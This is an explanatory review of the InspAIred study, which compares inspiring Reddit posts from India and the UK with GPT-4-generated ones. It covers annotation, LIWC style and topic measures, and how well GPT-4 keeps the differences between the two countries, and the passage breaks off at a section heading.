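# Cross-cultural inspiration in human and LLM-generated posts: the InspAIred study by Oana Ignat, Gayathri Ganesh Lakshmy and Rada Mihalcea

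## What the study asked and how its posts were collected and labelled

InspAIred is a dataset of 6,000 short social media posts, and also the name of the study that used it. Three computer scientists wanted to compare inspiring posts by people in India and the UK on the discussion site Reddit with posts by GPT-4, a large language model (LLM) that OpenAI released in 2023. They instructed GPT-4 to write as a Reddit user from one of those countries. The dataset contains 2,000 real posts classed as inspiring, 2,000 real posts classed as non-inspiring, and 2,000 inspiring posts by GPT-4, with each group split equally between the two countries. The researchers released a preprint in April 2024, and the final paper appeared in May 2025 in the proceedings of *The 3rd Workshop on Cross-Cultural Considerations in NLP*. NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with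 human language.

In *InspAIred*, Ignat, Lakshmy and Mihalcea (2025) asked how inspiring posts differ between the two countries, how generated posts differ from real ones, and whether classifiers (models that learn from labelled examples to label new text) can tell all of these apart. They did this partly because a recommendation system that recognised inspiring posts could show people more of them, and partly because most earlier research on such content had used Western data.

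Oana Ignat, an assistant professor at Santa Clara University, works on AI systems that serve people equally well across languages, cultures and income levels. Lakshmy, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University when the paper came out, applies machine learning to cross-cultural questions and to social bias in online communication. Rada Mihalcea directs the Michigan Artificial Intelligence Lab and works on language models and computational social science, focusing on differences between cultures and languages, according to the University of Michigan's *Rada Mihalcea elected to American Academy of Arts and Sciences*. The study won a best paper award at the workshop, according to Santa Clara University's page *Ignat, Oana*.

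### What counts as inspiration

The study takes its concept of inspiration from the psychologists Todd Thrash and Andrew Elliot, who describe it as a state with three characteristics. The first is evocation, which means that something, such as a person, an idea or a work of art, triggers the state without the inspired person choosing it. The second is transcendence, an awareness of possibilities beyond ordinary concerns. The third is approach motivation, the urge to express the new vision or put it into practice. Oleynick, Thrash and colleagues (2014), in *The scientific study of inspiration in the creative process*, also distinguish being inspired "by" something from being inspired "to" do something. For example, someone might be inspired by a sunrise and then inspired to paint.

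Inspiration differs from feeling good, although its strongest known correlate is "activated positive affect", a pleasant and energetic mood. In *Inspiration* (2004), Thrash and Elliot compared people's vivid memories of being inspired with memories of that mood and of ordinary experience. As Oleynick and colleagues summarise the results, inspiration involved more transcendence and less sense of personal control. It also followed moments of insight, while the good mood followed the prospect of a reward. A detector of cheerful posts would therefore pick up some inspiring ones, but it would be detecting mood rather than inspiration.

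### The 2021 forerunner

Ignat had already tried to detect inspiring posts with three researchers at Facebook AI, Y-Lan Boureau, Jane Yu and Alon Halevy. The difficulty was that most social media posts are not inspiring. In *Detecting Inspiring Content on Social Media*, Ignat, Boureau and colleagues (2021) began with 1,000 Reddit posts, half of them from forums (subreddits) with "inspir" or "uplift" in the name. At least two of three annotators found only 167 of these inspiring, and most of those were inspirational quotes. The team then collected posts with comments containing "inspir" or "uplift", and answers to questions such as who had inspired the reader. This raised the yield to 1,225 inspiring posts out of 3,415. For a third batch, they trained a classifier on the posts labelled so far and used it to preselect 3,210 candidates, of which 3,054 were judged inspiring.

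The result was a balanced set of 11,592 posts. Many of the inspiring ones combine good and bad. In one, a boy runs triathlons with his brother, who has cerebral palsy, attached to him. The best classifier, a fine-tuned RoBERTa language model, was 87.2% accurate on posts held back for testing. That may overstate how well it detects inspiration, because many of the non-inspiring posts came from random subreddits, and telling talk of inspiration from unrelated chatter is probably easier than telling a moving post from a dull one on the same subject. Accuracy fell to 67.9% when the team trained RoBERTa on Facebook posts and tested it on the Reddit ones.

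### Collecting the real posts

For InspAIred, the researchers scraped about 5,300 posts and comments from Indian and British subreddits. They searched under tags for culture or discussion, using keywords such as "inspiration" and "motivation". The Indian subreddits were r/india and forums for the states of Kerala, Karnataka, Maharashtra and Tamil Nadu and for cities such as Chennai and Bangalore. The British ones included r/UnitedKingdom and r/London. The researchers had hoped to compare regions within each country but could not find enough local annotators.

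Ignat, Lakshmy and Mihalcea concede that people often inspire others without using the word, especially in cultures that talk less openly about such things, so a keyword search also affects any comparison between the countries. The country label is imperfect too, because it records where somebody posted, not where they come from. In one of the paper's sample posts from India, the writer asks "What is a common meal there?" and speculates about Indian tastes in food, which an Indian user is unlikely to have done.

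The researchers then filtered the posts with XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, which they fine-tuned on the 2021 data to label posts as inspiring or not. They chose a multilingual model because some Indian posts mix languages. The 2021 data did not target a particular culture, so the classifier learned a general notion of inspiration, and its accuracy on posts from India and the UK still had to be checked.

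### What the annotators decided

Three annotators from each country labelled 200 posts from that country, half of which the classifier had marked as inspiring. The British annotators came through Prolific, a platform for recruiting study participants. They had to live in the UK, have an approval rate above 98% and be eligible to vote, which served as an age check. The authors describe the Indian annotators as "reliable" but don't explain how they found them.

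All six annotators saw the 2021 definition, which describes something that "fills people with an animating or exalting influence", or that produces "rousing feelings, novel thoughts, or a motivation to act". The instructions add that annotators are not judging whether the poster is inspired. The example of an inspiring post is a maxim about mistakes making people stronger, and the non-inspiring example is a parent's grateful words about a little boy. Because the second example is plainly positive, the pair steers annotators away from treating warmth as inspiration. But the definition is looser than the one from psychology, since a rousing feeling is enough without an urge to act, whereas Thrash and Elliot require all three characteristics together.

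The annotators often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several annotators, came to 0.29 for India and 0.24 for the UK, close to the 0.26 of the 2021 study. Its formula is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the share of annotator pairs that agree and Pₑ is the share that would agree by chance. Zero therefore means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose that half of all votes are "inspiring". Two people voting at random would then agree 50% of the time, and a kappa of 0.24 corresponds to 0.5 + 0.24 × 0.5, or 62%. The Indian figure works out at about 64%. On the same assumption, all three British annotators agreed on only about 43% of the posts and split two to one on the rest.

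Annotators can disagree about a post without being careless. Ignat, Lakshmy and Mihalcea (2024) read the disputed posts and report in their preprint, *Cross-cultural Inspiration Detection and Analysis in Real and LLM-generated Social Media Data*, that the answers depended on personal beliefs, interests and upbringing. For example, someone with no interest in nature will probably not find the broadcaster David Attenborough inspiring.

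Because the annotators disagreed so much, the rule for turning their votes into labels matters a lot. The researchers counted a post as inspiring if at least one of its three annotators said so. They rejected a majority vote because it would exclude minority opinions, and because disagreement on a subjective task may reflect real differences between groups of people. This is a good argument for publishing every vote, which they did. It is a weaker argument for their rule, which still ignores "no" votes whenever one annotator says "yes".

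One "inspiring" vote was enough for a post to get that label, so an "inspiring" post in InspAIred is best read as one that some people would find inspiring. If half of the British votes were "inspiring" and split votes leaned each way equally often, nearly four in five posts would pass under this rule, against half under a majority rule. Vote counts exist for the 2021 data, where the same rule applied, and 1,517 of the 5,796 inspiring posts (26%) had only one "inspiring" vote. Ignat and colleagues report that their classifier misclassified these posts most often.

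### From 400 human labels to 4,000

The researchers then compared the classifier's labels with the annotators' labels. Accuracy is the share of posts on which the two match. F1 is calculated for the "inspiring" label only, using precision and recall. Precision is the share of posts the classifier labelled inspiring that the annotators had also labelled inspiring. Recall is the share of posts the annotators labelled inspiring that the classifier found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. Accuracy was 72.9% and F1 was 75.5% for India, compared with 73.5% and 80.1% for the UK.

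The authors considered this close enough to human judgement to stop annotating. That seems generous, given that the annotators disagreed with more than a quarter of the classifier's labels. It is also unclear how much better the classifier did than a constant guess. An accuracy of 73.5% and an F1 of 80.1% imply that the classifier and the annotators agreed on "inspiring" for about 53% of the British posts. That share is too high for a sample in which the classifier called exactly half of the posts inspiring, or for the even split of human labels in the finished dataset. The scores therefore probably come from a different mix of posts or a different way of computing F1. If the annotators called three quarters of the posts inspiring, which is quite possible under the one-vote rule, marking every post as inspiring would have been 75% accurate, slightly better than the classifier.

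The team next fine-tuned the classifier further on the annotated posts and used it to label the rest. Labels of this kind, which a classifier assigns in place of a human annotator, are called weak labels. They make up most of the real half of the comparison:

| Posts | India | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Real, inspiring, human label | 100 | 100 |
| Real, inspiring, weak label | 900 | 900 |
| Real, non-inspiring, human label | 100 | 100 |
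| Real, non-inspiring, weak label | 900 | 900 |
| Generated, inspiring | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Annotators labelled only 400 of the 4,000 real posts, and the classifier labelled the other 3,600. If its error rate stayed at the level measured before the extra training, the annotators would have disagreed with about 965 of its labels. The extra training may have lowered that number, but the authors report no score for the improved version on fresh posts. The same labels later serve as the correct answers when a classifier is trained to detect inspiration, which limits how well its scores can measure agreement with human judgement.

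Finally, the researchers removed real posts that two other classifiers marked as toxic or as hate speech, and filtered out profanity. The remaining real posts are therefore somewhat politer than Reddit as a whole. The researchers then read 100 random posts from each country and judged about 99% of them to be of good quality.

### How GPT-4 wrote its posts

GPT-4 takes its input as a list of messages with different roles. A system message sets the general behaviour, user messages carry requests, and assistant messages hold the model's replies. The researchers wrote five system messages, worded differently for variety, each assigning GPT-4 a country. In one, they told it to imagine being a person from India or the UK who uses Reddit regularly.

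After the system message, the researchers added a staged exchange. A user message asked for a Reddit post or comment about "what inspires you", of at most 100 tokens. (Tokens are the word fragments that a language model processes, and 100 of them make roughly 75 English words.) As the assistant's reply, the researchers inserted a real inspiring post, picked at random. A second user message repeated the request, and GPT-4's answer to it went into the dataset. This technique, few-shot prompting, usually gets better results than instructions alone because the model has an example of the desired output to follow.

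The samples came only from posts that a majority of annotators had found inspiring, a stricter standard than the dataset applies. The finished dataset has 200 human-labelled inspiring posts, so at most 200 samples were available for 2,000 outputs, and each was used at least ten times on average. Some of the similarity among the generated posts could come from this reuse as well as from GPT-4.

The whole batch cost about $50. In the preprint, Ignat and colleagues report that they each read 200 real and generated posts from each country to check their quality. The one author from India verified the Indian references and the few posts that switch between English and Tamil, and the team looked up doubtful facts on Wikipedia. Typos aside, they found 98% of the posts correct.

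These checks covered facts, grammar, style and cultural knowledge. The researchers did not ask annotators whether the generated posts inspired them, so those 2,000 posts count as inspiring only because the researchers had requested posts about inspiration. They also told GPT-4 to write as someone who felt inspired, whereas they told the annotators labelling human posts to judge a post's effect on a reader and ignore whether its writer felt inspired.

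## How inspiring posts from India and the UK differ

Ignat and colleagues compared the 1,000 real inspiring posts from each country by style and subject. The Indian posts were longer, scored as harder to read and contained more words about other people. The British posts had more to do with work, money and home. Most of the style differences are small, and several of the subject differences also appear in the non-inspiring posts.

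### How the measures work

Most of the numbers come from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that looks up every word of a text in a dictionary. The 2015 dictionary has almost 6,400 words, word stems and emoticons, sorted into categories such as family, work and religion. A word can belong to several categories; "cried" counts as sadness, negative emotion, emotion in general, a verb and a reference to the past, as Pennebaker, Boyd and colleagues (2015) explain in *The Development and Psychometric Properties of LIWC2015*. A category's score is the percentage of a text's words that belong to it, so a 50-word post with two work-related words scores 4 on work.

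The analytic index combines several of these percentages:

analytic index = articles + prepositions − pronouns − auxiliary verbs − adverbs − conjunctions − negations

The index comes from Pennebaker, Chung and colleagues (2014), who analysed more than 50,000 college admissions essays in *When Small Words Foretell Academic Success*. Students who used many articles and prepositions tended to use fewer of the other words in the index. Their essays described objects, events and plans fairly formally, while essays at the other end of the scale told personal stories. The original formula adds 30 to make most scores positive, but Ignat and colleagues leave this out. They write that the index can indicate "advanced thinking", which seems too strong, because its correlation with the students' college grades was only about 0.2, so it accounted for about 4% of the variation in them.

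The invented sentence "My aunt was very poor but she built a school" has ten words, so each is worth 10 percentage points. It contains one article ("a"), two pronouns ("my" and "she"), one adverb ("very"), one conjunction ("but") and no prepositions or negations. "Was" counts as an auxiliary verb, although it is the main verb here, because LIWC doesn't parse sentences. The index is therefore 10 + 0 − 20 − 10 − 10 − 10 − 0 = −40. "The founding of a village school by a poor woman" also has ten words and describes much the same event. Its three articles and two prepositions give it a score of +50, though it doesn't obviously reflect deeper thought.

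The other two style measures are simpler. Descriptiveness is the percentage of words that are adjectives. Readability is the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is higher for easier texts and usually falls between 0 and 100:

Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

### Differences in style

| Real inspiring posts | India, average (SD) | UK, average (SD) | Effect size |
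|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic index | −16.7 (18.0) | −17.1 (19.9) | 0.02 |
| Adjectives, % of words | 8.2 (7.8) | 6.6 (5.9) | 0.23 |
| Reading Ease | 36.3 (63.1) | 53.2 (52.2) | 0.29 |
| Words per post | 61.1 (59.8) | 43.9 (49.3) | 0.31 |

The standard deviation (SD) measures how much individual posts vary around the average. Ignat and colleagues report averages and SDs but not effect sizes. Dividing the difference between two averages by their pooled SD gives the effect size. Since both groups have 1,000 posts, the pooled SD is √((SD₁² + SD₂²) / 2). For post length, the effect size is (61.1 − 43.9) / 54.8 = 0.31.

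By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so all of these are small. If post lengths followed a bell curve, which they only roughly do, a random Indian post would be longer than a random British one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Statistical significance is not very informative here, because with 1,000 posts per country even an effect of about 0.09 is significant. The difference on the analytic index is well below that.

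An analytic score of about −17 is normal for English, although the researchers attribute the negative scores to Reddit users' many pronouns and few articles. The average word rates that Pennebaker, Boyd and colleagues report for six kinds of text, from novels to everyday speech, also give a score of −17.1. Tweets score −15.5 and blogs −20.5, while *New York Times* articles score slightly above zero.

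Readability is harder to interpret. Standard deviations of 63.1 and 52.2 are very large for this scale, so some posts must have had extreme scores, and missing full stops are a likely cause. A 100-word post with 1.4 syllables per word scores 68 if it has five sentences, but −13 if it has no full stops. Long names also lower scores. One mention of Thiruvananthapuram, the capital of Kerala, takes about eight points off a 60-word post. The lower Indian average therefore may not mean that the prose is more difficult.

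### Differences in subject

These are the LIWC scores for some of the categories that Ignat and colleagues report, in percent of words:

| Category | India, inspiring | India, non-inspiring | UK, inspiring | UK, non-inspiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 9.3 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 8.1 |
| Positive emotion | 4.5 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Family | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Religion | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
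| Work | 3.0 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Achievement | 1.9 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Reward | 2.0 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Money | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Home | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Some of these percentages are tiny. In posts of average length, the percentages for religious words amount to roughly one such word in every four Indian posts and one in every 23 British posts. The paper doesn't report standard deviations for LIWC scores, so readers can't calculate effect sizes. It also shows only the categories with the most significant differences, out of about 90 LIWC outputs, which probably makes the countries look more different than they are overall.

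In both countries, inspiring posts contained more words for achievement, reward, work, feelings and positive emotion than non-inspiring ones. A classifier assigned nine in ten of the labels, so this contrast partly reflects the words it had learned to link with inspiration.

The non-inspiring posts also help show whether differences between the countries are specific to inspiring posts. If Indian users mention religion more often in all kinds of posts, we can infer little from that difference about what inspires them. The India average minus the UK average is +0.3 for religion in inspiring posts and +0.4 in non-inspiring ones. The gaps are also similar in both kinds of posts for family (+0.2 and +0.3), work (−0.9 and −0.8) and achievement (−0.5 and −0.6). These four differences seem to apply to the forums in general.

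The gap for social words is +1.9 in inspiring posts and −0.4 in non-inspiring ones. For money words, it is −0.5 in inspiring posts and zero in non-inspiring ones. Of the categories in this table, these two are therefore the most likely to reflect a difference in what people find inspiring. Positive emotion is a weaker third candidate.

The "social" category includes every personal pronoun except the first-person singular ones, such as "I" and "me", as well as verbs such as "talk" and "share". Any post about an admired man, full of "he" and "his", will score high, so a high score doesn't necessarily reflect community spirit.

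To find topics, the researchers removed numbers, links, emojis and very common words, and reduced the remaining words to their dictionary forms. They weighted words and phrases by TF-IDF, which multiplies a term's frequency in a text by a factor that shrinks as more texts contain the term. They then grouped the terms into topics with methods such as non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the table V of term weights in each text as a product of two smaller tables, V ≈ WH. H lists the terms in each topic, and W gives the strength of each topic in each text. Finally, they plotted the results with Scattertext, a tool that shows which terms or topics are typical of one group of texts rather than another.

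A frequent topic was "people" in the inspiring Indian posts and "life" in the British ones, with words such as "career", "luck" and "pension". The non-inspiring British posts had a topic called "dark", about rain and winter, while the top topic in the non-inspiring Indian posts was "bot", which covered Reddit's rules and moderators. Some of those "real" posts were presumably automatic notices, which are easy to tell from inspiring posts, like the random posts in the 2021 data.

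Ignat and colleagues also list topics that set the real posts apart from GPT-4's. These were films and everyday living, including housing and summer, in the Indian posts, and exercise and jobs, with words such as "salary" and "savings", in the British posts. None of the published plots compares Indian posts with British ones, so the topics are only indirect evidence of how the two countries' posts differ.

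The paper's sample of an inspiring Indian post is about Baji Rout, a 12-year-old who refused to take British police across a river and was shot dead. The British sample celebrates Helen Sharman, Britain's first astronaut, and argues that equality should mean more than women catching up with men. Both writers admire a compatriot, one for resisting British rule and the other for achieving a first for women. LIWC has no category for colonial history, so its scores would miss much of what is Indian about the first post.

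### From word counts to culture

The Indian and UK posts may differ for reasons other than culture. The posts are mostly in English and written by Reddit users, and the four Indian states that the researchers mainly targeted are all in the south or west. Hindi-speaking northerners would have entered the sample mostly through national forums such as r/india. Amr Keleg criticises the assumption that Arabic speakers share one culture in the proceedings of *The 3rd Workshop on Cross-Cultural Considerations in NLP*, where InspAIred also appeared. The same objection applies to India, which has over 100 languages.

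The forums may also attract different people. Ignat and colleagues didn't match the posters by age, sex or income, and they recommend that later studies look at such factors. A forum with many students will probably have fewer posts about pensions, whatever the country. The keyword search could also have shaped the topics. Searching for "motivation" finds posts by people who want to go to the gym more, which may explain the British exercise topic.

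*MATCHA* (2026), a study of mental health posts on Chinese social media, had a similar problem when it compared them with Twitter posts. The posts differed more by platform and language than by disorder, and the study concludes that its design can't separate culture from platform, language, sampling, demographics and community. InspAIred has less of this problem because it uses one platform and mostly one language, but it still can't separate culture from sampling, demographics and community.

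In one paragraph of their preprint, Ignat and colleagues name three limitations of LIWC: it doesn't use context to tell a word's different senses apart, its developers validated it on long texts, and researchers are still studying how well it carries over to other languages and cultures. The published paper leaves out that paragraph and calls LIWC a "gold-standard" tool.

Three limitations of LIWC affect this comparison. *Psycholinguistic Analyses in Software Engineering Text* (2025) points out that LIWC finds positive emotion in "This is not good". It also warns that non-native speakers often use a narrower vocabulary, which can affect their scores. The program's manual, *Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count* (Pennebaker, Booth and colleagues, 2015), notes that foreign words are usually missing from the dictionary. An Indian writer's "mandir" (temple) may therefore not count as religious, which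 would make the measured gap in religious words smaller than the real one.

When Pennebaker, Boyd and colleagues calculated LIWC's reference averages, they left out texts of under 25 words and combined each Twitter user's tweets into one text. In the average British post in InspAIred, one more or one fewer word in a category changes that category's score by 2.3 percentage points. In *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text Using the Word Embedding Projection* (2026), a method that scored words by similarity of meaning covered more short posts than an exact-match dictionary and agreed better with the benchmark labels. The dictionary was a simple baseline rather than LIWC, which might have done better.

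Other researchers trust LIWC more. *The Role of Partisan Culture in Mental Health Language Online* (2025) describes it as "well validated" for finding differences in online language between groups, including cultural ones, and cites earlier research on Twitter users in India, South Africa, the US and the UK. Averaging over 1,000 posts also reduces random error a lot. LIWC is probably good enough to show that the Indian and British posts differ, but it can't show why they differ.

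### A similar study with a check on location

*Cross-Cultural Differences in Mental Health Expressions on Social Media*, by Rai, Shelat and colleagues (2025), is a closer comparison from the same workshop proceedings. It compared Reddit users in India with users elsewhere, about 95% of whom were in Western countries. The study divided users into four groups by location (India or elsewhere) and by whether they posted in mental health forums.

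Another study first selected users who had posted in India-focused subreddits. It then used a model to estimate each user's location from their vocabulary, choice of subreddits and posting times, and removed everyone whose estimated location didn't fit their group. Only 1,200 of the 4,185 users in the Indian mental health group remained. In a check of 100 random users, the estimated countries matched those the users had disclosed. The model may have rejected some people who did live in India, but the loss of 71% of the group suggests that posting in an Indian subreddit is weak evidence of living in India, and InspAIred had no such second step to check location.

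Rai and colleagues also matched the Indian mental health group with both groups from the rest of the world by estimated age and gender. The Indian users wrote more about the present, sadness, family and studies, and more often asked for help. The other users wrote more about the past, anxiety, diagnoses and drugs. Two clinical psychologists practising in India then rated the topics typical of the Indian group. Both considered 80% of the top 20 topics prevalent among Indian patients, but at least one of them considered only 56% of all 109 topics prevalent.

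One problem with this design is that most of the Indian users appeared to be in one state, Karnataka. The model may also label Indians who have moved abroad as living in India. Because it identifies Indian users by their vocabulary, it may select people who write in a typically Indian way, which would exaggerate the vocabulary differences the study finds.

As in InspAIred, Rai and colleagues found that social and family words were more typical of Indian users. But they also found that work and achievement words were more typical of the Indian group, whereas in InspAIred the British posts had more of both. The studies used different versions of LIWC and different comparison groups, so there is no reason to expect identical results. The subject of the posts may also affect these scores as much as the country does, since people use different words when they worry about exams than when they admire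 an astronaut.

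## How GPT-4's posts differ from real ones and whether they keep the differences between countries

GPT-4's inspiring posts are more formal, more positive and harder to read than real ones from the same country, and they vary much less. The generated Indian posts are longer than the generated British ones by almost the same margin as in the real data. But most of the differences in topic between the two countries disappear or reverse in GPT-4's posts.

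### Style

| Inspiring posts | India, real | India, generated | Effect size | UK, real | UK, generated | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic index | −16.7 (18.0) | −6.9 (10.0) | 0.67 | −17.1 (19.9) | −7.0 (11.4) | 0.62 |
| Adjectives, % of words | 8.2 (7.8) | 8.9 (3.6) | 0.12 | 6.6 (5.9) | 9.1 (3.9) | 0.50 |
| Reading Ease | 36.3 (63.1) | 12.1 (20.6) | 0.52 | 53.2 (52.2) | 29.6 (18.0) | 0.60 |
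| Words per post | 61.1 (59.8) | 66.9 (20.3) | 0.13 | 43.9 (49.3) | 49.9 (16.8) | 0.16 |

The table gives averages, with standard deviations in brackets. The effect sizes compare generated with real posts from the same country and use the same formula as before.

GPT-4's posts score about ten points higher than real ones on the analytic index in both countries, which puts them between tweets and *New York Times* articles. "More formal" is a safer description of what the index measures, though Ignat and colleagues call the generated posts more complex. When the researchers read a sample, they noticed that GPT-4 made no typos and used more articles and prepositions.

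Ignat, Lakshmy and Mihalcea also conclude that the generated posts are more descriptive than the real ones in both countries. The difference in adjectives is statistically significant in both, but the effect size is 0.50 in the UK and only 0.12 in India. If the scores followed bell curves, a random generated post would have a higher share of adjectives than a random real one 64% of the time in the UK and 53% of the time in India, where no reader would notice the difference.

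The generated posts also vary much less than the real ones. Their standard deviations for length and readability are only about a third as large. Some of this is due to the instructions, which set a limit of 100 tokens and so rule out long posts. GPT-4 presumably also used full stops consistently, which prevents the most extreme readability scores. Very short posts can produce extreme word percentages, since a single adjective makes up 20% of a five-word comment, but few of GPT-4's posts can have been that short.

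### Words and topics

Insight words, such as "think" and "know", are more than twice as common in the generated posts as in the real ones, rising from 2.3% to 4.8% of all words in India and from 2.2% to 4.9% in the UK. Positive emotion words rise from 4.5% to 7.3% in India and from 4.1% to 8.3% in the UK. Comparison words fall from 3.0% to 1.8% in both countries.

GPT-4's posts exaggerate some of what sets real inspiring posts apart. Compared with non-inspiring posts from India, real inspiring ones score 1.5 points higher on positive emotion and generated ones score 4.3 points higher. But exaggeration doesn't explain the difference in comparisons, which are more common in real inspiring posts than in non-inspiring ones but least common in GPT-4's.

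For India, GPT-4 often wrote about dedication and motivation, or about the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) and its mission to Mars. For the UK, it wrote about National Health Service (NHS) staff as heroes of the pandemic, and about resilience and determination. The topics that distinguish the real posts, such as housing and jobs, are more ordinary. The pandemic theme may be partly due to GPT-4's age. Its training data ended in September 2021 according to the paper in *The 3rd Workshop on Cross-Cultural Considerations in NLP*, or January 2022 according to the preprint.

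GPT-4's sample post for India is about APJ Abdul Kalam, an aerospace scientist who became the country's president. It mentions Kalam's "humble beginnings, insatiable thirst for knowledge, and absolute dedication" to India, but nothing he did. With the name changed, it would suit almost any admired scientist. The real post about Baji Rout is specific to him because it tells how the boy died. GPT-4's British sample is a little more specific than its Indian one, praising David Attenborough's documentaries and commitment to the environment.

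### Differences between the countries

Ignat and colleagues list how India and the UK differ in the real posts and in the generated ones, but they don't compare the two lists. Subtracting the UK average from the India average gives the country gap, which for work is 3.0 − 3.9 = −0.9 in the real posts and 3.0 − 1.9 = +1.1 in the generated ones.

| Measure | Country gap, real | Country gap, generated |
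|---|---|---|
| Work | −0.9 | +1.1 |
| Achievement | −0.5 | +0.9 |
| Money | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| Leisure | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Positive emotion | +0.4 | −1.0 |
| Family | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Social | +1.9 | +0.5 |
| Religion | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| Adjectives | +1.6 | −0.2 |
| Reading Ease | −16.9 | −17.5 |
| Words per post | +17.2 | +17.0 |

The paper reports scores for 20 LIWC categories. In GPT-4's posts, the gap between countries reverses for ten of them: work, achievement, money, leisure, health, insight, perception, male words, positive emotion and emotion in general. It keeps its direction for five (social words, religion, home, reward and negative emotion) and disappears for three (family, friends and feeling). Neither the real posts nor GPT-4's have a gap for female words or comparisons.

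These counts are rough. The averages are rounded to one decimal place, so a gap of 0.1 may come from rounding alone. The categories also overlap, and readers can't test the gaps for significance without standard deviations. If work scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of a gap would be 5 × √(2/1000), or about 0.22. Chance could then easily explain a gap of 0.2, but probably not one of around a point. Still, among the categories with a gap of at least 0.2 in both kinds of post, eight reverse direction and only social words and religion keep it.

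The reversal for work, money and leisure comes mainly from the British posts. Their share of work words falls from 3.9% to 1.9% and their share of money words from 1.2% to 0.4%, while the Indian scores for both barely change. For achievement, the Indian score changes most, rising from 1.9% to 3.5%.

In the real posts, the differences between countries in the use of social words and words about money seemed the most likely to reflect a difference in what people find inspiring. In GPT-4's posts, the difference in social words is only about a quarter as large, and the difference in words about money is reversed. The difference in religious words remains, but it also appeared in the non-inspiring posts.

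The gaps between countries in length and readability are almost the same in GPT-4's posts as in real ones. But because the generated posts vary so little, these gaps separate the countries more sharply. The effect size for length rises from 0.31 to 0.91, so a random Indian post would be longer than a random British one about 74% of the time, up from 59%. GPT-4 may have imitated the length of the real posts the researchers showed it, if those posts came from the country it was asked to imitate, which the paper doesn't specify.

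### Knowing about a country

Ignat and colleagues checked the generated posts manually and concluded that they "possess cultural knowledge". The preprint's examples of verified references include ISRO's scientific progress, Attenborough's work and the Olympic titles of the British boxer Nicola Adams. GPT-4 very likely knew such facts, but a writer can get every fact about a famous person right and still choose a subject that few people in the country would write about.

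The preprint also lists the educator Sal Khan among its Indian references. Khan was born in the United States to a South Asian family, so an accurate post about his work isn't necessarily typical of India. The preprint credits all three researchers with cultural knowledge of the UK but doesn't describe any of them as British.

The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede makes a similar distinction in his "cultural onion". Its outer layers are symbols, heroes and rituals, which outsiders can observe, and its core is values. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) uses Kalam as its example of an Indian hero. Naming Kalam is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 knows the outer layers, but weak evidence that it knows the values at the core.

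The researchers also gave GPT-4 a strong hint by naming the country. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026), which tested models on Portuguese culture, argues that country names and famous local names in a question inflate cultural alignment scores.

Models can also have information about a culture and fail to use it. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) used 3,672 conversations with hints about a user's country, such as a local shop or the format of a phone number. The models then had to answer a question about a picture, using that country's units or currency. They could identify the country about 80% of the time after one hint and almost always after two, but they used the right units much less often. Instructions to work out the user's background before answering closed the gap for the larger models.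 The comparison with inspiring posts is limited, though, because inspiration has no right answer as units do.

### One prompt against many threads

The prompt could also explain many of these results. GPT-4 answered one direct question about what inspires it. The real posts came from many threads, where people may have been discussing a job or a flat when they wrote something a reader found inspiring. If researchers asked those people directly what inspires them, many would probably name a hero or talk about resilience, and few would mention their savings.

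This could explain why the posts became more positive in both countries. It could also explain why some country gaps disappeared, if those gaps came from the threads' subjects. But it doesn't easily explain a reversal. Removing British threads about jobs would close the gap in work words without creating one in the other direction. The new gap could come from how GPT-4 portrays India, or Indians might really mention work more often when answering that question.

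A fairer comparison would put the same question, with the same word limit, to people in both countries. Alternatively, GPT-4 could reply to the threads that the real posts came from, without instructions to write about inspiration. Researchers could then calculate

D = (India − UK, generated) − (India − UK, real)

for each measure, with a margin of error. D is zero if the model reproduces the country gap exactly. For work words in InspAIred, it is 1.1 − (−0.9) = 2.0. Repeating the test with several prompts would show how much of D depends on the wording.

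Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, come close to the first design. They gave people and models the same 14 story summaries and asked for the moral of each. The people came from 14 combinations of country and language and wrote 588 morals. The researchers told the models to answer as native speakers from the same countries. Readers preferred the morals by GPT-4o and Gemini, but these varied less between languages and drew on a narrower set of values. So models can produce more uniform answers than people even when given the same task.

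However, there was little cultural difference to reproduce. Morals by people writing in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42, where 1 means identical in meaning, and those in the same language were only 0.011 more similar. Wu and Piper replaced about 12% of the human morals because they looked AI-generated. This could exaggerate the contrast, although they report that including the replaced morals didn't change the results.

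Mismatched tasks are also a problem in *Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026), which compared survey answers about what matters most in people's own cultures with descriptions of nine countries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Important figures received only 1.2% of the labels for Indian answers, while religious rituals received 9.9%. The question asked about "artifacts, practices or other attributes", which may have steered people away from naming anyone, so the low share for figures is only tentative evidence that heroes like Kalam aren't central to how Indians see their culture.

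The three models' errors correlate at about 0.97, which the study attributes to a shared bias, but the method would produce high correlations anyway. It subtracts the same human scores from every model's scores, and architecture and physical spaces make up 45% of the human labels on average. Any model that spread its mentions evenly over the 11 categories would fall about 36 points short in that category. Long answers tend to spread mentions more evenly, because each category counts once per answer, however briefly the model mentions it.

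### Similar answers in other studies

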